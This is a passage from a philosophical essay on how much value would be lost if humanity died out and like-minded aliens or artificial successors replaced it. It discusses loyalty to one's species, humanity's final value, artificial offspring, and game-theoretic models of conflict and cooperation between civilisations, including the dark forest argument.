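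On this account, loyalty gives only weak reasons, which apply once we have met our duties to all persons. Pugh and colleagues are not sure that it gives any. They need a test that allows partiality to brothers but not to one's own race, and they discuss the philosopher John Cottingham's suggestion that acceptable partialities are those we need to flourish. By that test, racism would become acceptable if it ever helped people flourish. They could say that only attachments with a value of their own count, but they note that Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, another defender of partiality, both doubt that belonging to humanity is such an attachment.

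In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his former supervisor, the philosopher Jeff McMahan also thinks the tie between members of a species is weak. He places it with shared race, at the opposite end of the scale from the tie between parent and child. He adds that close ties give us stronger reasons to help but don't weaken our reasons not to harm outsiders. You have more reason to rescue your daughter than a stranger, but it would be absurd to say that you have much less reason not to kill the stranger. Loyalty to humans could therefore justify rescuing them first without justifying harm to outsiders.

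We can put a number on loyalty by supposing that someone gives human well-being w times as much weight as anyone else's. To her, humanity's future is worth w times its impartial value, while the successors' future is worth what it was before. The fraction of value lost, as she sees it, is then

1 − rq/w

If successors would recover 95 per cent of the impartial value, so that rq is 0.95, the results are as follows.

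| Weight on human well-being (w) | Fraction lost as she sees it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.91 |

According to Pugh and colleagues, McMahan thinks that even if species membership matters, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans. That suggests a figure like 1.1, which still makes the loss modest. The loss becomes nearly total only if we care about unknown humans of the distant future as parents care about their children. An alien with the same loyalty to its own kind would see the replacement as a gain. The table therefore shows how much someone would mind being replaced, while the impartial loss is 5 per cent in every row.

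She might also be loyal to humanity without ranking outcomes in its favor. You can save your brother while admitting that it would be better if the two strangers lived. Similarly, she can work to keep humanity going and still admit that replacing it with the aliens would be nearly as good.

Surveys might show how common such loyalty is, but they have mostly asked about extinction without replacement. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, who considered preventing extinction a priority for society. They might have answered differently if good successors were going to replace us. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* introduces a questionnaire for philosophers that comes closer, because it mentions the possibility that a new species of humans replaces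 us. It would help to ask people separately whether they would resist their successors and whether they think the result would be worse, since many might resist without thinking it would be.

### Hostile aliens

We can justify fighting back against aliens who want to kill us without appealing to partiality toward humans. A third species with no stake in the war could agree that we were in the right and come to help. Each of us might be free to surrender our own life, but those who can protect their children or neighbours probably ought to, because of ties much stronger than shared species.

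Even hostile aliens might treat one another well, so their victory could destroy little of the future's value. Humans would still be justified in resisting, because the aliens would have no right to take over, just as a burglar has no right to your house even if he would make better use of it.

### Happier aliens

Singer's benevolent aliens have little reason to kill us, since they would lose almost nothing by leaving us the Sun. They are more likely to ask for the other stars, arguing that they would get 20 per cent more value from them than we would.

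If we accept the offer, nobody dies and the future improves, so an impartial judge should want us to accept. We might be permitted to refuse out of loyalty, as a family may keep a farm that the neighbours would run better, but it is harder to see why loyalty would require us to. You owe your brother special concern because he exists and has a history with you. The humans who would have lived around those other stars don't exist yet, and if we accept they never will. Someone who thinks we owe it to them to create them has to believe we have duties to merely possible people, and would have to explain why we don't have the same duties to merely possible aliens.

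Williams's managerial aliens are a harder case because they would change the people already here. We can object to that without claiming that the human way of life is better. Most of us would also object to human reformers who painlessly removed our opinions, and a right to make up our own minds applies to both cases.

### Aliens with exactly our values

If the aliens are as loyal to their own kind as we are to ours, each side may be permitted to favour its own, and the two could still end up as rivals. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him was in the right, and that he was also in the right when he struck it down. We can't work out from permissions of this kind which side's victory would be better.

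If aliens share our impartial concern for everyone and are exactly as good as we are at acting on it, they would gain nothing by removing us, because the future would be worth the same and eight billion people would be dead. Aliens who invaded anyway would either be making a mistake or not share our values.

In the plague case, loyalty gives us a strong reason to prevent the plague. It gives us no reason to regret that the aliens come afterwards, because no humans are left to side with and the aliens take nothing that any human could still use. Someone who believes that r and q are both near 1 can therefore still think we ought to work very hard to prevent our extinction, for the sake of the people alive now and perhaps our species, rather than because the universe would otherwise contain much less of value.

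### Humans as the stronger side

People who sympathise with the resisters may feel differently when humans are the ones arriving with better weapons. Williams observes that many people approve of group loyalty, up to a point, in subordinate groups but oppose it in dominant ones. McMahan's distinction between helping and harming explains part of this. If humans and a weaker species were dividing up empty planets, we might be allowed to favour our own settlers, but we would not be allowed to drive the other species off a planet where it already lives.

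Robert Nozick tested the related claim that we may eat animals because we are cleverer than they are. If that were true, aliens who were cleverer than us by the same margin would be allowed to eat us. Williams doubts that this refutes meat-eaters, who might care about how much an animal understands rather than how much cleverer we are. People who appeal to loyalty can't make a similar reply. If humans may sacrifice aliens for humanity's sake simply because humanity is ours, aliens may sacrifice us for the sake of their own kind.

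Suppose humans wipe out the weaker species and then use its planets as well as it would have. By the argument of the earlier sections, this destroys little of the future's value apart from the deaths. Many people would be appalled by that conclusion, and loyalty to humans can't be the reason, because humans gain. The killing explains some of the reaction. But if they would also be sorry to hear that the species had died out on its own, and that human settlers had then moved in and lived just as well, they must think a civilisation can have a value that an equally happy successor does not replace.

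## Whether humanity's own continuation has value

According to premise 2 of the argument that like-minded successors make the loss small, the future's value depends on what minds exist and how they live, regardless of their ancestry. People who would regret the end of a civilisation even if equally happy strangers replaced it seem to reject this premise. If they are right, humanity's continuation has some value that successors can't supply, and the loss is larger than 1 − rq.

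### Humanity as something to cherish

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that more happy people would live. The other, which he favours, is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. The proper response to things with final value, such as great works of art and wonders of nature, is to want them to survive.

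The two reasons can lead to different judgments about when people live. Suppose trillions of people could live all at once before humanity dies out, or the same number of equally happy people could live over millions of years. Someone who only counts happy lives should be indifferent. Frick can prefer the longer history, because cherishing something doesn't commit us to wanting more of it. Finneron-Burns illustrates this with the Great Sphinx, which we can want to keep without wanting more Sphinxes. She objects that humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. But this does little to weaken Frick's view, since we can keep a forest going without making it bigger.

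Frick says humanity is special because of its capacity for language and reason, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art, music and science, and its sense of history. The aliens in the plague case have most or all of these traits. If all that matters is that somebody has them, the aliens preserve nearly everything. But the traits might instead be reasons to cherish humanity itself. You may love a friend for her wit without being willing to exchange her for an equally witty stranger. On this reading, the aliens also have final value, but it doesn't make up for the loss of humanity's.

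Frick also calls these capacities unique. If humanity's value depended on their uniqueness, discovering a second civilisation with the same capacities would make ours less worth saving, which seems odd. The fine cathedral at Reims doesn't make us think less of the one at Chartres.

In another of Frick's examples, each human generation starts from scratch and knows nothing of the ones before. The species survives, but he thinks that "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". If so, part of what we want to keep is a shared memory and body of work, which doesn't have to belong to creatures with human bodies. Machines that kept our libraries might preserve more of it than those humans would, though aliens who arrived after the libraries were gone would preserve almost none.

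### An original and a copy

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person treats the statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", when we should care about the statue itself as well as its beauty. By the same reasoning, someone who would happily exchange humanity for slightly happier aliens treats humanity as a mere container for well-being.

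Suppose a fire destroys Picasso's *Guernica* and the museum hangs a perfect copy in its place. Visitors see exactly what they saw before, but most people would think something is missing. Sass suggests in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* that the original connects us to Picasso, and maybe to the Spanish Civil War, in a way no reproduction can. If a painting's history can affect its value, perhaps a civilisation's history can too.

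The aliens would differ from humanity, though, so we could value them and still regret humanity's loss. If *Guernica* burned and someone then found a masterpiece by an unknown painter, we would be delighted with the discovery but would still miss *Guernica*.

Sass points out that people who want to maximise value can explain much of this without any bias, by saying that history adds to a painting's value and makes the original worth more than the copy. If the same applies to civilisations, this still contradicts premise 2. But the extra value then has a definite size, so a large enough improvement would outweigh it.

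Cohen's bias has limits too. Bader, in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, expresses them as a condition. We should replace x with y only if

y − x > Δ(x)

where Δ(x) is the extra value x has as the particular thing it is. If humanity's future is worth 100 and its particular value is 20, successors must be worth more than 120 to justify replacing us.

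Bader objects that the replacement would also have particular value once it existed. Suppose we could build machines whose future would be worth 110. We should refuse, because 110 is less than humanity's 120. But if somebody builds them anyway, their particular value, say 22, brings their total to 132, so we should then be glad of the replacement even though we were right to oppose it.

This is a serious problem in the machine case, where the successors exist only if we make them. It is less serious in the plague case, because the alien civilisation, with its particular value, arises whether or not the plague strikes. The plague destroys the particular value of our civilisation without creating a new one, and the aliens gain only room to expand.

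Nebel doubts that the bias is justified just because something is valuable and already exists. We don't try to keep a chalk drawing on the pavement forever, or cling to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. He proposes that we should preserve things worth caring about for their own sakes when lasting longer would be good for *them*. Ending can be bad for a friendship, but a friendship that never begins loses nothing. This would favour humanity over machines that nobody has built yet. But it requires that things can go well or badly for humanity itself, not just for individual humans, which is harder to accept.

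Even then, a longer existence might not always be better. Nebel says some good things, such as conversations, have a proper end. Handfield, in *A good exit*, expects that our descendants will eventually have impartial reasons to hasten the end of the species, but that the last generations' attachments and projects will give them reasons to delay it.

### Projects that outlast us

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler looks for the loss in the lives of people who already exist. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks how you would feel if you knew you would live a full life but everyone else would die in a disaster thirty days after your death. He also considers a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but everyone becomes infertile, so there will be no more generations.

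Scheffler thinks most of us would despair in either case and lose interest in much of what we do. There would be little point in starting research on a cancer treatment that would take fifty years to develop. He concludes that the value of many of our activities depends on people living after us, including people we will never know.

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, builds on this to argue that our existing attachments give us strong reasons to want humanity to continue and flourish. Greaves, in a review of the book, lists these as reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. Scheffler thinks we want a chain of generations to continue, with each producing the next in the familiar way. Aliens and machines would not be part of that chain.

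Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, uses two science fiction cases to separate the survival of our species from the survival of our culture. In one, aliens kidnap the people of Calgary and raise their descendants in ignorance of human culture. We might still wish those descendants well, but Crocker thinks that most of Scheffler's reasons for caring about them would be gone. In the other, aliens crash on Earth when the last humans are in their seventies. They study our culture eagerly and soon debate whether Hamlet was really mad. Crocker thinks that the humans would still regret the end of their species, but much less than if their culture were ending too.

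That seems right, and it suggests that the answer depends on the project. A mathematician who wants a theorem proved can be satisfied with any successors who prove it, although they may not need her help. Someone restoring a cathedral needs successors who find it standing and want to look after it, someone writing her grandmother's biography needs readers, and a cancer researcher needs successors who get cancer. The aliens in the plague case, who arrive after millions of years and have never heard of us, can help only the mathematician. Machines that kept our libraries and buildings could help everyone except the cancer researcher.

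Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, agrees that we can reasonably care a great deal about humanity's future, but thinks this is because we are attached to humanity rather than because we contribute to its future. If he is right, we would still have reason to mind humanity's end even if successors took over all our projects.

Scheffler's point may matter a lot to people now, but it adds little to the impartial loss from a plague. The victims would have little time to despair. Scheffler does suggest that it matters whether later generations actually exist, since a pill that made us falsely believe in them wouldn't reassure us beforehand. But even if their absence removed half the value of eight billion lives, that loss would equal four billion lives, which is tiny beside Sagan's 500 trillion.

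### Artificial offspring

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, uses Scheffler's idea to argue for making artificial successors. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Our lives have more meaning if others live on after us.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that make this more likely.
3. Creating artificial offspring is more likely to secure it than having biological children.
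4. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

Danaher uses "artificial offspring" to mean beings like the android Data in *Star Trek*, who think much as we do and share many of our values but are less prone to disease and infirmity. They would carry on our science and art, and might do so for longer. Danaher thinks that creating them would make our own lives more meaningful. He doesn't claim that we have a duty to create them or that we should do it for their sake.

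Danaher finds support in Scheffler's infertility case. We would despair even though the people who will never be born are strangers to us, so the reason can't be that we want descendants of our own. Danaher infers that we want future beings to live lives like ours, and that it doesn't matter whether they are human. But the strangers in Scheffler's case would have been human, so our despair shows that they don't need to be our relatives but leaves open whether they have to belong to our species. Crocker's case of crash-landed aliens is better evidence for Danaher's view.

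One objection is that artificial offspring might feel nothing. Danaher replies that we can only infer consciousness from behaviour, even in humans, so this should worry us no more than the possibility that future humans will feel nothing. But we seem to have evidence about future humans that we lack for machines, because future humans will have brains like ours, and each of us knows that at least one such brain is conscious.

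Another objection is that our values come from having bodies like ours, so beings who never fall ill might not care about what we care about. Danaher answers that pursuing knowledge, creating art and relieving suffering don't seem to need a fragile body. This is plausible for mathematics, but much human art is about sex, illness and death.

Danaher also accepts that we could have both kinds of offspring, and his argument best supports having both. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humans will carry on our projects, and a 50 per cent chance that machines would carry them on if humans failed. Building the machines raises the chance of success to 90 per cent. But if the machines might also destroy us and abandon our projects, building them lowers the chance of success once that risk exceeds about one in nine. We gain nothing in either case by arranging for humans to die out.

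### Two civilisations instead of one

People who mourn a dying language may think that the world is richer with more languages in it, even if they don't believe that its speakers' grandchildren will be worse off speaking Spanish. Similarly, if humanity dies out and aliens fill our planets with equally happy people, total well-being is the same, but the universe has lost a whole tradition of music, jokes and ideas about how to live.

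This argument is compatible with premise 2, because variety depends on what minds exist and how they live, not on their ancestry. But it conflicts with the formula 1 − rq, in which the value of successors' use of our resources does not depend on how much of the same thing already exists elsewhere.

Its main weakness is that the successors are like-minded, and the more they resemble us, the less variety the universe loses when we disappear. If they are very different, the universe loses more variety, but we also have less reason to expect q to be close to 1. Small differences might still be valuable, though, since Dutch and English are closely related and it would be a pity to lose either literature.

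The loss also depends on how many other civilisations there are. If the value of variety grows with the logarithm of their number, each new civilisation adds less than the one before, and going from two civilisations to one loses about 27 times as much of this value as going from 40 to 39. Successors are most likely to use our resources in a crowded universe, where losing one civilisation makes little difference to variety.

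The argument from variety also gives humans no special claim. A civilisation that encouraged experiments might become more varied across a thousand galaxies than two cautious ones would, so someone who cares about variety should prefer adventurous aliens to humans who all want to live the same way. If two civilisations never meet, nobody enjoys the difference between them, so accepting the argument requires believing that variety is good even when no one benefits from it.

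### Fanciullo's question

Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* against the idea that humanity has value beyond the well-being of its members. He is responding to Frick, Scheffler, Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard. Kaczmarek and Beard think that by letting humanity end we would wrong past people who made sacrifices for future generations.

Fanciullo asks us to imagine humanity continuing indefinitely with lives that are all slightly worse than no life at all. He thinks extinction would be better than this, and expects his opponents to agree because they want humanity to flourish. If the lives were all just worth living, survival would be better. He then changes the bad lives into good ones, one at a time. If only well-being matters, survival becomes better than extinction once the good lives outweigh the bad. If humanity has value beyond well-being, survival should become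 better sooner, and Fanciullo asks how much sooner.

If the answer is one life sooner, the extra value is trivial. If it is much sooner, Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose the point. His opponents might say that some of these outcomes are neither better than extinction, worse than it, nor exactly as good, just as neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius. But they would still have to say where survival becomes definitely worse, and he thinks any answer would be just as arbitrary.

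He admits that this doesn't prove humanity has no extra value, since there could be a right answer we don't know. We face the same difficulty almost whenever we compare different goods. Nobody can say exactly how many broken legs saving Venice from the sea would be worth, but that doesn't show Venice has no value beyond the pleasure it gives. Even people who care only about well-being have to decide how much happiness makes up for a given amount of agony.

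Frick could also reply that humanity has final value only while its members' lives are good overall. Fanciullo objects that the extra value would then affect the choice between survival and extinction only when total well-being was exactly zero. That is true, but the extra value could still affect the choice between humans and successors. If the human future contains 100 units of well-being and the alien one 105, an extra 10 units for humanity reverses the ranking. The drawback is that humanity would lose all 10 units at once if one more bad life meant that its members' lives were no longer good overall. The extra value could fade gradually instead, but we would again have to decide how quickly.

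### What extinction does to the living

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns instead starts from contractualism, on which an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably object to any principle that allowed it. People who never exist can't object to anything, and she doesn't think the loss of civilisation gives anyone grounds to object either. In her view, causing extinction is wrong only because of the early death, pain and distress it would bring to people who already exist.

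This view resembles what Torres calls an equivalence view, and on it, having successors makes almost no difference to how much is lost. Only Scheffler's proposal, of the four, fits easily with this view, because the last generation's despair harms existing people.

But Finneron-Burns's view is about what makes an act wrong, while premise 2 is about what makes an outcome good. If an asteroid kills everybody, nobody has acted wrongly, yet we can still ask how much was lost. So someone could accept her view and also believe that humanity has final value.

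Finneron-Burns later argued that humanity is separate from the individuals who make it up, and that what is good for one can be bad for the other. For example, people might suffer for the sake of the species if they had to give up a great deal to prevent a climate catastrophe. She isn't sure whether any value humanity has could outweigh that suffering.

### Weighing humanity against welfare

We can measure humanity's extra value by asking how many good lives it is worth. Call this number A, and let H be the number of good lives in humanity's future, so that successors would produce the equivalent of rqH. Replacement makes the future better overall only if

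rq > 1 + A/H

The table uses Sagan's 500 trillion lives for H and assumes that the successors provide no extra value of the same kind. The middle column gives the total loss, as a percentage of H, when rq is 0.95.

| Humanity's extra value, in good lives | Total loss when rq is 0.95 | rq at which replacement breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 5.002% | 1.000016 |
| 1 trillion | 5.2% | 1.002 |
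| 50 trillion | 15% | 1.1 |
| 500 trillion | 105% | 2 |

If humanity's continuation had extra value equal to the lives of everyone now alive, successors who did 0.002 per cent better than us would still outweigh it. To justify keeping humanity when successors would do 10 per cent better, that extra value would have to be at least 50 trillion lives.

Fanciullo's examples show the problem with a figure that high. Assuming Sagan's population, 50 trillion people would live over the next million years. If humanity's extra value were that large no matter how its members' lives went, a million years of lives as bad as ordinary lives are good would be no worse than painless extinction, which hardly anyone would accept. Frick could avoid this by saying that humanity has this value only when its members flourish, but he would still need a reason to set the value so high. So for people who add up the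 value of individual lives, humanity's extra value is probably too small to outweigh a large gain in welfare.

The extra value of humanity's own continuation matters much more if humanity's future would be short. If only 50 billion more people would live, or about a thousand years' worth at Sagan's rate, an extra value of eight billion lives is 16 per cent of the total. Some people think nothing is lost when possible future people never exist. On their view, humanity's extra value could be all that extinction destroys beyond the harm to the living.

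We may not have to choose between keeping humanity and the gain in welfare. Frick's reason for cherishing humanity isn't a reason to want more of it, and Cohen's is a reason to keep what we have. A flourishing humanity around one star could satisfy both while its successors used the rest of the galaxy, though a few humans in captivity probably could not.

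## How a meeting of civilisations could end in cooperation or conflict

If humans kept one star while successors used the rest of the galaxy, the two sides would have to coexist, unlike in the plague case, where humans and aliens never meet and so have nothing to agree on. A meeting can decide who gets the resources, which matters from the impartial standpoint only if one side would use them better. It can also lead to war, which destroys value whoever wins. If two equally good civilisations fought over a region and each used up a tenth of the region's value in fighting, a fifth of that value would be lost even though the winner's q was 1.

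### What contact could bring

*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) sorts possible encounters into beneficial, neutral and harmful ones. The benefits range from learning that we are not alone to getting help with hunger, disease or dangerous technology. We could also gain from a failed attack by studying the machines left behind. Neutral aliens might hide from us, escape our notice, or be so dull that the public lost interest in their broadcasts.

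Harm could be deliberate or accidental. Selfish aliens might want to eat us, enslave us or get rid of a rival, though a society that can cross interstellar space probably has easier ways to obtain food and labour. Well-meaning visitors could still bring a disease, an invasive species or a computer virus. The list of harmful outcomes is the longest of the three, but Baum and colleagues warn that this does not make harm likely. They don't estimate probabilities, and anyone can lengthen a list by dividing one danger into several.

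Aliens would probably be much stronger than us. Humans have had radio for little more than a century, and other civilisations have probably had it for far longer. If civilisations with radio typically last a million years, the chance of meeting one in its first century is one in 10,000. Aliens who could reach us would also have technology we lack. Baum and colleagues conclude that we would almost certainly lose a war, so the outcome would depend mainly on what the aliens wanted.

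Their main reason for hope is that aggressive civilisations may not last. Those that expand too fast may exhaust their resources and collapse, which could be why we see none. The survivors would be careful societies with little need for Earth, except perhaps those that expand as fast as they can sustain. This is less comforting if Hanson and colleagues are right that fast expanders exist and arrive soon after they become visible.

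Baum and colleagues deliberately consider only what happens to humanity, so an encounter they class as harmful might still leave the future about as valuable as it would otherwise have been, if the victors used our resources well.

### Universalists who attack

Baum (2010) argues in *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter* that aliens who care about everyone would not necessarily be safe to meet. He calls an ethics universalist if it values the same things equally in whichever civilisation they occur. He thinks the outcome of a meeting depends on whether the two sides need the same resources, value the same things, are equally efficient at producing those things, and can destroy each other. The two sides could fight, ignore each other or cooperate, one could sacrifice itself, or both could race to be the first to commit suicide. The table shows one way the first three factors could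 produce these outcomes.

| Same resources? | Same things valued? | Who produces more? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Irrelevant | Mutual neglect |
| No | Yes | Hardly matters | Cooperation |
| Yes | Yes | Both the same | Peaceful sharing |
| Yes | Yes | One side | The less efficient side gives way, or the other removes it |
| Yes | No | Each produces more of what it values | A fight |
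| Yes | No | Each produces more of what the other values | A race to self-destruct |

The fourth factor determines how violent these outcomes can be. If neither side can destroy the other, a fight may turn into a stand-off that looks much like neglect.

If humans and aliens both wanted as much happiness as possible, and a planet held 1 unit of happiness under humans but 1.2 under aliens, one civilisation might sacrifice itself. Even aliens with no bias against us would have a reason to take our planets, and universalist humans would have the same reason to give them up. Singer's promise to side with happier aliens commits him to something like this. Baum compares the case to the utility monster, an imaginary creature that gets so much more out of everything than we do that some theories imply we should feed ourselves to it.

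The race to self-destruct follows from simple assumptions, absurd as it sounds. Suppose humans value happiness and aliens value forests, but a human planet holds 1 unit of happiness and 3 of forest, while an alien planet holds 3 of happiness and 1 of forest. Humans would then prefer aliens on every planet, and aliens would prefer humans. Whichever side died first would get 3 units per planet of what it values. The survivor would get 1, and would have to carry on because an empty planet would be worse. If they divided the planets equally, each side would average 2 units per planet. A race with even odds would also average at most 2, and it could end with both sides dead.

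Universalists might also attack us to protect others. Baum and colleagues imagine aliens who value civilisations for their own sake, see how quickly humans are changing the Earth's atmosphere, and conclude that we would destroy other civilisations if we spread. They would have reason to strike early, since a civilisation becomes harder to destroy as it expands.

Among humans, universalism usually favours peace because we are so alike that a war makes nearly everyone worse off. It should favour peace with aliens too if they resemble us that closely. But two honest universalists could each believe they would do 20 per cent more good with a planet than the other would, and neither could easily prove it. Aliens could also lie about their ethics, and Baum advises caution about anything they tell us.

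### Why most disputes have a peaceful solution

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states ever fight, since war is costly and both sides would be better off agreeing to the same result without it.

Imagine two civilisations disputing a region worth 1 in total. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1. A war is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side, and both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.4. More generally, if A would win with probability p and the costs of war are c_A and c_B, both sides prefer peace whenever A's share is between

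p − c_A and p + c_B

This range exists even if one side is much stronger. If A would win 90 per cent of the time, both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.8 and 1. Aliens would not necessarily gain by attacking us, though Baum and colleagues may be right that they would defeat us easily. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, they would do better to leave us the Sun if they would lose more than one hundred-billionth of the galaxy by fighting us.

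Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over, and that neither would rather gamble on getting all of it than accept a share. Stars are easy to divide, and even civilisations with self-referring values can usually compromise, since each kind can flourish in its own half. But no division would satisfy a civilisation that cannot tolerate any other kind of mind.

Rational rivals may still fight because they know different things. If each is sure it would win, each expects a war to leave it with 0.9 of the disputed value after the damage from fighting, and no split can give both that much. They could avoid this by revealing their strength, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating, and some advantages only work while they are secret. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders badly underestimated Japan's army. The Japanese could not correct them, because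 the Russians wouldn't have believed them, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

The other main cause of war is that neither side can commit to keeping a bargain. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

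If the side that strikes first in the disputed region wins 80 per cent of the time, each side expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from attacking, and no split gives both of them 0.7. In this example, peace cannot be guaranteed once striking first wins more than 60 per cent of the time. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused wars between states by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly exaggerated this advantage, they did not think it made war inevitable.

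He thinks states more often go to war because one of them is growing stronger. If an older civilisation would beat us 90 per cent of the time today but only 50 per cent of the time in three centuries, a war now is worth 0.8 to it. Once we had caught up, we could make it settle for just over 0.4. We would promise it 0.85 for ever to avoid a war now, but we can't bind our descendants to that promise. It might therefore attack even if it never expected us to attack, to avoid having to accept a worse peace later. Powell (2006) traces both kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power.

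All of this can happen even if the two sides have the same values and don't hate each other. But shared aims make war less attractive, because each side loses less when the other gets the resources. Let q be how much each side values the other's use of the region relative to its own. An even split is then worth 0.5 + 0.5q to each. If each side also counts the other's losses in war at the rate q, striking first is worth 0.8 + 0.2q − 0.1 − 0.1q, or 0.7 + 0.1q.

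| Value each sees in the other's use (q) | Even split | Striking first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Peace is therefore stable, despite the large advantage of striking first, if each side thinks the other would do more than half as much good with the region as it would itself. Each side must also believe that the other judges it this favourably. If humans suspect that the aliens put q at 0, they may strike first even though they admire the aliens' way of life.

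### The dark forest

The "dark forest" argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, compares the universe to a forest full of silent hunters. In the novel, every civilisation wants above all to survive, and civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter stays the same. None can be sure of another's intentions, and a weak civilisation may suddenly overtake a strong one. On this argument, a civilisation should keep quiet and immediately destroy any other it finds.

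*Dark Forest Theory*, a formal reconstruction of the argument, points out that the wish to survive and the limited supply of matter are not enough to establish this conclusion. Bargaining theory helps to identify the further conditions it needs. Striking first must bring a large advantage with little loss to the attacker, and both sides must be unable to reassure each other. If the attacker lost nothing by striking, even a small advantage in going first would make it impossible to guarantee peace.

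*A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) argues that contact could lead to a Hobbesian trap, in which two sides attack out of mutual fear although both would prefer peace. For example, suppose each side values the outcome at 1 if both hold back, 0.8 if it attacks while the other holds back, 0.3 if both attack, and 0 if it holds back while the other attacks. Each side would rather leave a peaceful neighbour alone, but holding back is its better choice only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the other will hold back too.

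Fearon thinks that states could easily solve this kind of problem by talking. This might be much harder with aliens. An exchange with a planet 50 light years away takes a century, and Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis doubt that we could translate an alien message correctly. The trap is therefore more plausible between civilisations at different stars than between countries, and even two civilisations with exactly the same values could fall into it.

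### What an attacker would have to risk

Noahpinion's *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* distinguishes fearing "Space Hitler" from thinking it rational to become him. A few murderous civilisations would be enough to make the galaxy dangerous, but the dark forest argument requires nearly every civilisation to have good reason for murder.

Distance makes a surprise attack less attractive. Observers 100 light years away see the Earth as it was a century ago. A weapon they launched at half the speed of light would take another 200 years to arrive, so it would have to defeat a civilisation 300 years more advanced than the one they saw. The possibility of rapid progress is supposed to justify striking early, but it is also a reason to doubt that the strike would succeed.

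The target may also have spread to many settlements. If it had 1,000 and an attack had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, about ten would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about one in 23,000. Any survivors would have strong reason to retaliate. A surprise attack therefore makes most sense against a young civilisation on a single planet, like ours, but such a civilisation also poses the least immediate threat.

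Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, argues that an attacker would need to be extremely sure of success and would have to fear retaliation from civilisations it had not detected. In a bargaining model, this risk increases the expected losses from war. If striking first wins 80 per cent of the time, raising each side's losses from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the value of attacking from 0.7 to 0.4. That is less than the 0.5 each side gets from an even split, so the split becomes stable again.

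Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that if we found one civilisation nearby, there would probably be many others we had not found. Since those others have not attacked us, something may be restraining them, and it may restrain the one we found too. If both sides reasoned this way, they could avoid the trap. But this reasoning might be wrong, because the unseen civilisations might not have noticed us yet.

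Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examines sixteen earlier treatments of whether to strike and drops an assumption made in ten of them, that every civilisation knows which others exist. In one example, a civilisation knows that its neighbour will attack it in every later round. On average, it still exists at the start of 2.63 of three rounds if it strikes first, but only 1.91 if it does nothing. Yet an unseen civilisation might punish it for striking, or protect it if it held back. Striking is therefore certain to remain the better choice only if the chance of such intervention is at most 44.5 per cent. If the civilisation plans 200 rounds ahead, the limit falls to 3.9 per cent.

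This does not make restraint the right choice, because an unseen civilisation could just as easily reward aggression. In an odd example from Dam, a civilisation might reveal itself to a weak enemy by attacking. A stronger enemy might then expect the weak one to strike the attacker first, and use its only weapon on another target. Dam's limits also allow for the most unfavourable beliefs about what unseen civilisations would do, so someone with good reason to think those civilisations would not interfere could accept a higher chance. The result weakens the claim that striking first is the only rational policy, but a civilisation might still be right to strike in a particular case.

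The other half of the argument, keeping quiet, may not be possible. Dam points out that anything capable of acting takes up space and is not perfectly cold, so others could in principle detect it. The Earth's air has been rich in oxygen for hundreds of millions of years, which distant astronomers could recognise as a likely sign of life. Any nearby civilisation that wanted to eliminate every possible rival would have had plenty of time to sterilise the planet. Our survival is only weak evidence that there are none, since we could not be here if one had succeeded.

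### Trade between mature civilisations

Two civilisations that have each spread over many stars and made most of the scientific discoveries available to them should have less to fear from each other. Neither can destroy the other in a single attack or is likely to overtake it suddenly. If expanding civilisations hold at least 100,000 galaxies each, as in the model by Hanson and colleagues, two of them could fight over their border without much risk to the rest of their territory.

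It would be optimistic to expect a civilisation to be peaceful merely because it is old. In reply to that hope, *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) argues that every living thing has probably evolved to compete for resources, and that any species controlling a great deal of them has probably kept a strong urge to live and multiply. But such a species can still prefer trade to war if it gains more from trade.

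Shipping ordinary goods between stars would be slow and take a lot of energy, and both sides would have the same chemical elements at home. Information takes much less energy to send, so civilisations could exchange music, mathematics, machine designs and the histories of their worlds. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) suggests that advanced aliens might give young civilisations very little science, for fear of helping them destroy themselves, but share more freely with older ones.

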